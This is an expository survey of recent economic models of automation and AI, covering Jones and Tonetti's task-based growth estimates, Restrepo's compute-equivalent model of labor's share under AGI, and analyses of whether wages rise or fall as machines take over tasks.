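In the CES form, labor-augmenting technology (B) grew by 2.3 percent a year and capital-augmenting technology (A) shrank by 1.0 percent a year. In the task model, A fell because firms spread their capital over more and more tasks. This is a better explanation than the literal reading of the CES form, in which machines got worse for seven decades.

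One of the paper's results looks odd at first: switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that moment it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have. If it improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster, and wages and rental prices stay the same, then after ten years the machine does the task for about 30 percent less than the worker would. Productivity growth is therefore

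baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Baseline growth is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus anything else that raises productivity everywhere. In private business the baseline is roughly −0.1 percent a year, so the growth comes from machines improving faster than people. That adds about 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.3 percentage points, which brings total growth to about 1.2 percent a year.

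To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed the automation rate x, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. They put it at 1.7 percent. With σ = 0.3, automation contributes 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, to the growth in B. B grew by only 2.3 percent, so baseline growth is −0.1 percent. This is an upper bound, because they assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labor. They base the assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

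A baseline near zero is more plausible than it may seem, because the official data already count rising education as an increase in labor. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a college graduate working without a computer today is much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one was in 1950.

### Asking ChatGPT what machines had taken over

No statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it for a long list of tasks that were essential to a sector in 1950 and still are, and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task at various dates, and Jones and Tonetti took an unweighted average.

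By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Workers still received 58 percent of income in 2023, as one would expect if the remaining fifth of tasks were weak links.

Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic, and in their January 2026 draft they called it the weak point in their results. The method also leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950. They treat a new kind of work as a new way of doing an old task, so "till the soil" covers tilling with an ox and tilling with a satellite-guided tractor.

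If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The calculation would then no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, though they might have.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Their best-known result is that at least 87 percent of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had been unable to automate any task that people were still doing in 1950. This assumes that machines and people would still have improved at their actual rates.

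The Baumol effect explains why tasks that machines cannot do would hold growth back. Machines did a third of tasks in 1950. If they had improved at those tasks but taken on no others, their work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have been almost zero by 2023, instead of 42 percent. Making a machine better at something that already costs almost nothing hardly raises output. Growth continued because machines kept taking over tasks that were still expensive.

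In agriculture the loss is 28 percent. In the four industries, where the freeze starts only in 1987, it ranges from 20 percent for computers to 57 percent for motor vehicles. For private business it is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity had fallen. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for a halved automation rate. They concede that inventors would presumably have worked on other things if automation had been impossible, so the calculation assigns credit for past growth more than it describes what would have happened.

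The exercise supports the view that growth has depended on machines taking on a wider range of tasks. AI may therefore raise growth a lot if it spreads to many kinds of work, but less if it stays confined to a few.

### Infinite software

How much would it help if machines became infinitely productive, but only at some tasks? Let s be the share of income that now pays for those tasks. In the CES formula each group of tasks contributes a term in proportion to its share of income, and because the exponent is negative when σ is below one, the term shrinks to zero as the group's output grows without limit. What remains is a fraction 1 − s of the original sum. Raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) shows that output is multiplied by

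(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. For cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, Jones and Tonetti assume half of labor's share, or about a third of GDP. The table gives GDP as a multiple of its present level:

| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Infinite cognitive work, with displaced workers moving to other tasks |
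| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 4.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 54 |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1 percent richer, and unlimited free cognitive work would make it 19 percent richer. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's published article, puts cognitive labor at half of all inputs and also reports a 19 percent gain, which the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

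These gains are too low in one respect because the formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people who used to do cognitive work did nothing afterwards. The last column shows the gains if they instead move to the remaining human tasks, doubling the workforce there, and are as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, with capital unchanged. At σ = 0.3, GDP then rises by 48 percent, which is two and a half times the gain without the move but still modest for an economy with unlimited cognitive output.

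The gain also depends heavily on σ. Infinite cognitive work raises GDP by 19 percent if σ is 0.3 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75, though both values are within the range of gross complements. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite. The estimates of σ also come from economies in which no task was close to free, so applying them to an infinite supply is a long extrapolation.

The calculation also leaves out any effect on research. Infinite cognitive work would presumably include inventing better robots, which would shrink the list of tasks that only people can do.

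### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti's simulations include this feedback, which they call a flywheel. Ideas make machines more productive, better machines take over more tasks, automation raises output, and the economy spends a fixed share of output on finding more ideas.

One simulation continues the patterns of the private business sector since 1950. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. In both, people themselves improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure the authors chose by introspection. Each simulation has three versions, which differ in how many tasks machines eventually take over:

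| Tasks automated in the long run | Labor share | Growth if past patterns continue | Growth if all machines improve like computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Falls to 0% | Explodes | Explodes before 2060 |
| All but a fraction that shrinks toward zero | Stays near 64% | Rises slowly toward 19% a year | Explodes before 2060 |
| 97 percent | Rises to 100% | Rises, then falls to 0.5% a year | Rises, then falls to 0.5% a year |

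The permanent weak links in the last row have the opposite effect on labor's share from full automation. Once machines do 97 percent of tasks in almost unlimited quantities, their work costs next to nothing. Output becomes Y = BL, and workers receive all of it, although they do only 3 percent of the tasks. If machines could also do that last 3 percent, labor's share would go to zero. The long-run division of income therefore depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks, and on whether people are willing and able to replace those tasks with cheaper ones.

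When past patterns continue, growth accelerates very slowly. It reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. The January draft put that gain at 19 percent. For about 75 years the three versions are almost indistinguishable, so no one alive today could tell from growth data alone which one they were living in. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of the authors' February talk, reports that full automation leads to infinite income in about two centuries.

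If all machines improve like computers, growth in the simulation starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and reaches nearly 10 percent by 2040. Income per person in 2040 is about 2.4 times what it would have been on the old trend. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent. Because the simulation starts at twice the usual growth rate, it is better read as a description of a hypothetical economy than as a forecast.

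Whether growth explodes when the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero depends on a measure of feedback, Φ. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / output growth.

Growth explodes if Φ is above one, because each round of growth sets off a larger one, and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one. Continuing past patterns gives a Φ of (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, and a more exact calculation gives 0.95. The computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent gives a Φ of about 2. At that value, with no further drag, the starting growth rate would imply infinite income after about 23 years. The simulation takes almost 40 years because the last weak links take time to automate.

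When Φ is just below one, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted long-run growth rate. With population growth of 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, and a Φ of 0.90 implies 9 percent. The prediction of a slow start is much better supported than any prediction about the long run.

### How much depends on σ and the pace of automation

Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics and questioned its inputs. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disputes the pace of automation, expecting robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten classroom. The blogger thinks machines will soon outdo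 people at any of these that growth requires, and adds that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are not human labor.

Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do everything, so their disagreement with the model is about when that happens. If people's share of tasks keeps falling at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, it will take about 170 years to go from 19 percent to 1 percent. At 4 percent a year it would take 74 years, and at 20 percent only 15. The historical data stop between 2017 and 2023, so they are little help in judging whether recent AI has changed the rate. But the rate held fairly steady as computers and the internet arrived, so the burden of proof is on those who expect it to jump tenfold. The blogger's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, and similar progress on physical work is a prediction.

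σ matters as well, and in more than one way. If it were 0.5 and the automation rate stayed at 1.7 percent, the approximation for Φ would give 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if past patterns continued. Nor does a low σ guarantee a slow acceleration. In *Data-Driven Automation*, tasks can be gross complements and capital's share still approaches 100 percent, because automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth becomes infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

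Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes how the January draft models innovation. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task, whereas real inventors would have strong incentives to work on whichever task was holding back the rest. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, and letting machines help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of only replacing them.

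Inventors who target bottlenecks would speed up automation, as long as those tasks have been neglected and are not intrinsically hard. Digital workers would make a difference only if they could do things that existing capital cannot, so assuming they will matter amounts to assuming faster automation. The suggestion about machines that help people is more fundamental, because with permanent weak links the model's long-run growth rate equals the rate at which people improve, 0.5 percent a year. If AI tools made nurses or electricians 2 percent more productive every year, growth would settle at 2 percent and labor's share would still rise toward 100 percent.

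Bayesian Investor expects weak links, such as limited energy, to persist after robots arrive. These could restrain growth as much as human labor does, but the income from them would go to the owners of power plants and land instead of workers.

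## The case that labor's share vanishes while people keep working for pay

In the simulations with permanent weak links, workers end up with all the income because machines can never do the last few tasks. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which machines can eventually do every task, but computing resources may be too valuable to use on all of them. People still work for pay and on average earn more than before AGI, but their share of income falls to zero.

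### Two premises

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, uses AGI to mean computer systems that can do all economically valuable work, physical as well as cognitive, without human help. The model divides the economy into many kinds of work. The amount done of any one kind is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. Total output depends on all the X's together. It has constant returns to scale, but Restrepo assumes little else about it, so tasks can be complements or substitutes.

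The first premise is that α eventually settles at a finite number for every kind of work. Any job can then be automated, though doing so may cost more than it is worth. For physical work, Q stands for a bundle of compute and energy, and where customers prefer a person, Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute can make up for the person's absence. The second premise is that the economy's total compute, though finite at any date, grows without bound. The model takes this growth as given and does not include anyone's decision to pay for it.

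Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Energy, logistics, science and national security might be bottlenecks, while arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics might be supplementary.

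This makes "bottleneck" broader than "weak link". In a CES economy with any finite task elasticity, every task is a bottleneck in this sense, even if tasks are gross substitutes, because a task that stays scarce while everything else multiplies becomes ever more valuable. Work is supplementary only if its price stops rising however rich people become.

Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. Once α is finite for every task, spreading compute evenly over all tasks would make output grow at least in proportion to compute, so output in an efficient economy has no upper limit. For output to keep growing, either the amount of each kind of bottleneck work must keep growing or the value of one more unit of it must keep rising. A fixed number of people cannot supply ever more work, so if only people did it, its value would eventually exceed the cost of the compute that could do the same work.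 The value of supplementary work may never get that high, in which case firms leave it to people.

### Comparative advantage

To illustrate how the division of work changes, suppose an economy has 100 people and each unit of output requires one unit of bookkeeping and one unit of plumbing. Anyone can do either job. One unit of compute matches a person at bookkeeping, but matching a person at plumbing takes ten units.

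| Compute | Who does the work | Output | Wage | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 people in each job | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 60 | 80 people do the plumbing; 20 people and compute do the bookkeeping | 80 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1,200 | 100 people do half the plumbing; compute does the rest | 200 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 100 people do a tenth of the plumbing; compute does the rest | 1,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
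| 100,000 | 100 people do about 1% of the plumbing; compute does the rest | 9,182 | 0.91 | 1% |

With 100 units of compute, people and machines each specialize in what they do relatively well, as David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to imply they should. Compute does all the bookkeeping and people do all the plumbing. With 1,200 units, the same division would produce 1,200 units of bookkeeping but only 100 of plumbing, which would limit output to 100. Putting most of the compute into plumbing doubles output.

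Restrepo points out that only one of the two countries in Ricardo's example has to specialize. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. People, as the small country, still specialize in the work where they save the most compute. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's paper to a common comparison of people with ants. Even a vastly more capable AGI might benefit from trading with people, because anything it does for itself takes resources it could have used for something else.

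### Why output becomes a sum

The simplest case is the one in which all work is a bottleneck, so that compute eventually does some of every task. Each person working on a task then frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. For each task, let E be the compute assigned to it plus the compute that people save there:

E = Q + αL, so that X = E/α.

Labor no longer appears as a separate input. The economy divides a total amount of E among tasks, and under constant returns, output is proportional to that total.

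People add most to the total by doing the most compute-intensive work they can, and Restrepo calls the α of that work their compute equivalent. If H is the sum of everyone's compute equivalents and Q now stands for all compute in the economy, then

Y = A(Q + H),

where A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. In the example, a unit of output takes 1 + 10 = 11 units of compute, so A is 1/11. H is 100 × 10 = 1,000. With 1,200 units of compute, output is 2,200/11, or 200.

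This has the same form as Y = AK + BL, the equation for full automation, but it rests on the weaker assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes only within each task. Output becomes a sum however strongly the tasks depend on one another. Any supplementary work that people do and firms never automate adds a separate term to output. That term is always less than A times those people's compute equivalents.

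In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, so growth explodes only if compute growth explodes. Growth is faster when compute is also used for scientific research, but Restrepo concludes that it still explodes only if compute growth does.

### A ceiling on wages

A plumber in the example saves ten units of compute, each worth 1/11 of a unit of output, and so earns 10/11 of a unit, or about 0.91. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead. The wage stays at 0.91 however much compute the economy adds, unless new technology makes each unit of compute more productive.

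This ceiling depends on how much compute a person's work takes relative to other work, so better algorithms do not necessarily lower it. If both jobs took half as much compute, each unit of compute would be worth twice as much and the wage would not change. If only plumbing improved, taking five units instead of ten, the wage would fall to 5/6, or about 0.83.

Firms leave supplementary jobs to people only when people do them for less than the compute would cost, so workers in those jobs earn less than the ceiling. Fortune (2026) reported the paper as arguing that most human work will never be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may survive this way. The model does not show how much work is supplementary.

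The paper's title refers to how little output would depend on people. If half of the people in the example stopped working, output would fall by 50 percent if there were no compute, but by only 0.5 percent if there were 100,000 units of it.

### Human compute and the world's chips

If nobody earns more than the compute that could replace them, total wages are at most AH, while the owners of compute receive AQ. So

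labor share ≤ H/(Q + H).

Restrepo illustrates this bound by assuming that replacing a person takes as many operations a second as a human brain performs, between 10^15 and 10^18. For eight billion people, H is then between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, so far below H that the bound is above 99.9 percent and therefore uninformative. At the 10^54 operations a second that Restrepo cites as a long-run possibility, labor's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

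The figure of 10^21 comes from a 2023 estimate, and capacity has grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis from a research group that tracks AI, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the total is about 4 × 10^22. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. If it kept growing at that rate, the bound would fall as follows:

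| Operations per second to replace one person | Compute equivalent of eight billion people, relative to AI chips at the end of 2025 | Labor share at most 50% | Labor share at most 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 200 times | 2031 | 2036 |
| 10^16 | 2,000 times | 2033 | 2038 |
| 10^18 | 200,000 times | 2038 | 2043 |

These dates would matter only if machines could do all work by then, because until they can, scarce human skills can earn more than the ceiling. Brain estimates are also a crude stand-in for α, since a program might need far less or far more computation than a brain uses to do the same job. Errors in counting chips matter much less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90 percent range that spans about a factor of two, and an error that large would move the dates by about nine months.

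Counting raw operations may also understate recent growth in useful capacity. Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, grew 4.6-fold over the same year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, about a quarter of the human population. This estimate assumes the agents run on cheap models, which could not replace people at everything.

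### Can compute keep growing?

In a discussion published with Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether compute will keep growing as he assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013, and chips are approaching the limits of miniaturization. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware progress, and from 2014 to 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach limits too, after which more computing power would cost proportionally more. Firms might then find further automation unprofitable and stop adding compute.

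AI chips have done better than the microprocessors in that comparison. Epoch AI estimates that their cost-effectiveness improves by about 30 percent a year, but the stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so most of the growth came from higher spending. That spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and it cannot outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that growth in the computing power sold each quarter has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

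Slower growth would delay the fall in labor's share without preventing it. If compute doubled only every two years from the end of 2025, the bound would reach 50 percent between 2041 and 2061, depending on the brain estimate. Labor would keep a substantial share only if compute stopped growing while people's combined compute equivalent was still large relative to it, as in the example at 1,200 units, where workers receive 45 percent of income. Restrepo's model cannot show whether compute will stop growing that early, because it leaves out the AK model's central question of whether the income from machines is enough to pay for more of them.

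### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo argues that average wages after AGI must be at least as high as before. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced there as people did before it existed, they would earn their old wages, assuming constant returns. If the AGI economy paid them less, their move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so it must pay them at least their old wages. In the example, a bookkeeper and a plumber who left together would produce one unit between them, or 0.5 each, which is less than the 0.91 they already earn.

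The argument is about average wages, so wages in some occupations can still fall. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it, and average wages could fall. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He shows that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, though workers who own no land could be worse off.

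Thompson and colleagues also object that the comparison is with an economy that has no automation at all. Today's economy is partly automated, and they think it unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest. Suppose an economy has 100 people and 10,000 units of compute, and the compute can do only bookkeeping. All the people do plumbing, output is 100, and each person earns 1, because more bookkeeping is worthless without more plumbing. Once machines can also do plumbing, output rises to 1,000 and the wage falls to 0.91. If plumbing took only one unit of compute, the wage would fall to 0.5.

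Restrepo's analysis of the transition allows for such losses. If compute is the limiting factor, firms wait to automate a job until they have enough compute, and total wages rise smoothly. If algorithms are the limiting factor, firms automate each job as soon as it becomes possible, and workers' pay drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only those workers could do. So average wages after AGI can be higher than they would have been without automation, yet lower than they were just before AGI arrived.

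### What if only a person will do?

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace people in all work, since sports fans, for example, pay to see human struggle and achievement. But they think output could still grow without limit if machines could do enough kinds of work. Labor's share could also vanish, provided that the price of the remaining human work stopped rising.

They also question constant returns, because scarce materials may limit production and because people tend to spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Neither would preserve labor's share if compute can do all the work involved at a finite cost. Competition would still keep people from earning more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, and the owners of scarce materials would take part of the remaining income. Labor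 could keep a lasting share, even with unlimited compute, if people insisted on human work for its own sake and paid ever more for it as their incomes grew.

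## Whether wages rise or fall as labor's share shrinks

The average wage is labor's share times output per worker, so it would rise even if the share fell from 60 percent to 6 percent, as long as output per worker grew more than tenfold. The models of full automation predict both a collapsing share and rapidly growing output. Which effect is larger depends on what makes the share fall.

### Why more capital helps workers

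The result that more capital never lowers the wage, given two inputs and constant returns, also requires unchanging technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, gives a short proof. Let k be capital per worker and f(k) output per worker. Each unit of capital earns its marginal product, f′(k), and workers receive the rest:

w = f(k) − k × f′(k).

An additional unit of capital raises output by its marginal product, all of which goes to the unit's owner. Under diminishing returns, it also lowers the return on existing capital, and workers gain what the owners of that capital lose. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, the return doesn't fall, so the wage stays the same.

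Wages can grow quickly even as labor's share falls toward zero. In the CES economy the wage is proportional to (Y/L)^(1/ε), so if capital drives growth, wages grow at 1/ε times the growth rate of output per worker. If ε is 2 and output per worker grows by 15 percent a year, wages grow by about 7.5 percent a year, several times faster than in the industrial era.

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once there is enough capital for the larger population. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain. A common objection is that nobody will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. In a forum post on full automation and wages, Trammell replies that a kilowatt-hour could then produce a lot of valuable goods, so power companies could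 charge a lot for it.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, extend the optimistic result to better technology, many goods and many kinds of workers. If returns to scale are constant, markets are competitive and technology does not change the interest rate, at least one kind of worker must gain from better technology. The average wage must also rise as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and in most data they are becoming cheaper.

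The assumption about the interest rate is the weak point when it comes to full automation. With one good and one kind of labor, their argument amounts to

change in total wages = extra output from the same inputs − capital stock × rise in the return on capital.

If saving brings the return on capital back to its old level, workers receive the whole gain. But if machines can build machines without human help, the return stays high no matter how much people save. Wages can then fall if owners gain more than the increase in output.

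### Robots that compete with workers for capital

Trammell and Korinek show how this can happen in an economy with two ways of producing. A fraction z of capital is equipment that people use, and the rest is robots that work alone:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α × (BL)^(1−α).

A is the output of one unit of capital in robot form, and B is labor-augmenting technology. Once robots are worth building, owners keep capital in equipment only if it also earns A. When robots improve, owners therefore move capital out of equipment until what remains is scarce enough to earn the higher return. Workers end up with fewer tools. Setting the two returns equal gives a wage of (1 − α)B(α/A)^(α/(1−α)), which grows at the rate

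g_w = g_B − α/(1 − α) × g_A.

Wages rise only if g_B is greater than α/(1 − α) times g_A, which is half of g_A if α is 1/3. Labor-augmenting technology has improved by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, wages would rise as long as robots improved by less than 4 percent a year. If robots improved by 10 percent a year, wages would fall by 3 percent a year and halve in about 23 years.

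Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labor-depleting. It is consistent with Acemoglu's proof, because adding capital still cannot lower the wage in this economy. Wages fall because technology improves one use of capital more than the other.

Robots might instead work alongside people and use the same equipment, as in the model where rising wages eventually make expensive robots profitable. Wages then grow at the rate of overall productivity growth minus α times the rate at which robots improve. If α is 1/3 and robots get 10 percent cheaper every year, overall productivity has to grow by about 3.5 percent a year to keep wages from falling. It has grown by 1.2 percent a year in US private business since 1950. In both models, whether wages rise or fall depends on what inventors choose to improve, and after full automation they would probably choose robots.

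### Scarce land

Land can lower wages even if robots take no equipment away from workers, because more machines have to share the same land with them. Trammell and Korinek use the production function from their analysis of growth with natural resources, in which capital and labor together receive a share ᾱ of output and landowners receive the rest. If only machines improve, the wage is proportional to

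Y^(1 − ρ/ᾱ).

Wages therefore rise with output only if ᾱ exceeds ρ. With a land share of 5 percent, ρ must be below 0.95, which means that ε must be below 20. More generally, ε must be below 1 divided by land's share. The table shows what happens to wages when output rises a thousandfold, as a multiple of the initial wage:

| ε | No scarce land | Land share 5% | Land share 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
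| 2 | 32 | 26 | 13 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

At land's current share of income, the effect is weak. Even if machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall by only 30 percent while output rises a thousandfold. If progress makes people and machines equally more productive, wages stagnate instead of falling. Trammell therefore considers constant returns a reasonable approximation, as long as the economy stays fairly close to present conditions.

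But full automation could take the economy very far from them. If the elasticity between land and other inputs were 0.5 instead of one, ε would have to be below 10 at the start, and that limit would fall as land's share rose. Caselli and Manning similarly point out that if robots need some rare earth, its owners might receive the benefits of new technology instead of workers.

### Workers who cannot change jobs

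The results so far concern average wages. Trammell and Korinek point out that a skill few people can acquire affects other workers' wages the way land does, but skilled workers receive a much larger share of income than landowners do. Suppose that share stays at 30 percent and the elasticity of substitution ε between machines and other workers is 5. When output rises tenfold, skilled wages also rise tenfold, while other workers' wages fall by 28 percent. Other workers gain only if ε is below about 3.3.

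Their wages would recover if they could move into the better-paid work. Caselli and Manning show that if people can freely choose an occupation, pay differences reflect only training costs and how unpleasant the work is, so all wages rise together. They consider this a reasonable approximation in the long run, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed much less. This long-run adjustment is less help to someone in the middle of a career. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), which covers the years to 2030, people displaced from cognitive work by AI have to search for jobs in other occupations.

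Automation can also reduce inequality if machines replace a scarce skill. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which AI narrowed productivity gaps among workers in coding, customer service and writing. They also cite studies in which it widened such gaps, including among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

### A race between automation and capital

Even with one kind of worker and no scarce land, wages can collapse if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds capital. Korinek and Suh (2024) study this using a version of the task model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI means AI that can do every task people can do.

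Korinek and Suh divide work into very small, unchanging tasks that recombine into new jobs. They prefer to measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do it. At any date, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. If it has one, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually do every task.

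With a task elasticity of 0.5, output follows the same formula as before, multiplied by the productivity of the whole economy, A:

Y = A/(b²/K + (1 − b)²/L).

A worker earns more than a unit of capital until the automated fraction of tasks, b, reaches K/(K + L), because until then there is less labor for each human task than capital for each automated one. Some people then work on automated tasks alongside machines, output becomes A(K + L), and a worker earns A, the same as a unit of capital. This can happen while many tasks still need people.

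Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61 percent of tasks automated, which gives a labor share of 66 percent. The formula then implies these wages:

| Tasks automated | Wage with 4.6 units of capital per worker | Wage with 46 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.94 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 5.60 |
| 85% | 0.50 | 7.71 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 6.56 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 2.56 |
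| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If capital stays at its initial level, further automation lowers wages immediately, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. With ten times as much capital, automation raises wages until machines do about 85 percent of tasks, and then wages fall by more than 90 percent. More capital delays this fall but cannot prevent it, because once machines can do every task, the wage is A regardless of how much capital there is.

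The rising part of the right-hand column matches what happened in farming. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), 80 to 90 percent of American workers farmed in the 18th century and fewer than 2 percent do now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. The commentary concludes that workers should hope for AI that far outperforms them at the tasks it takes over, because its output will then be cheap. That is good advice only while important tasks remain for people.

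Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, in which households choose how much to save:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do all tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do all tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
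| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20-year and 5-year horizons are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so they are inputs to the model and not predictions from it.

If some tasks always remain unautomated, the outcome depends on the automation rate, x. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. Wages grow at twice x until x reaches 9 percent, when wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year. Above that rate, capital can't keep up with automation, and wage growth slows. When x is 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year, and when x is above 18 percent, they collapse to A and stay there.

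By this standard, the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year is very safe, and even a fivefold increase would help workers. But the thresholds depend on A, the productivity of fully automated capital, which nobody knows. If A were 0.2 instead of 0.5, capital could grow by only 3 percent a year, and an automation rate above 3 percent would make wages collapse.

More saving, the apparent remedy, may also speed up automation. Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given, but in Acemoglu's growth model it depends on the supply of capital, because plentiful capital makes it more profitable to invent ways of using capital in place of workers. Wages in Acemoglu's model always rise in the long run, but a higher saving rate lowers them at first and can permanently slow their growth.

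Korinek and Suh also consider several changes to their model. If a fixed factor such as minerals receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the fixed factor holds back capital accumulation while automation continues. If people differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking minority may earn ever more while everyone else earns A. But if AI also automates research, A rises, and wages can recover after a collapse.

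A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages would grow fastest if the government let automation proceed freely until year 14 and then slowed it. Wages would keep growing exponentially, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have had.

### How low would the final wage be?

Trammell and Korinek agree that wages would probably rise at first, but that speeding up the process behind centuries of wage growth could eventually lower them. They argue that data on today's economy cannot show where wages would end up.

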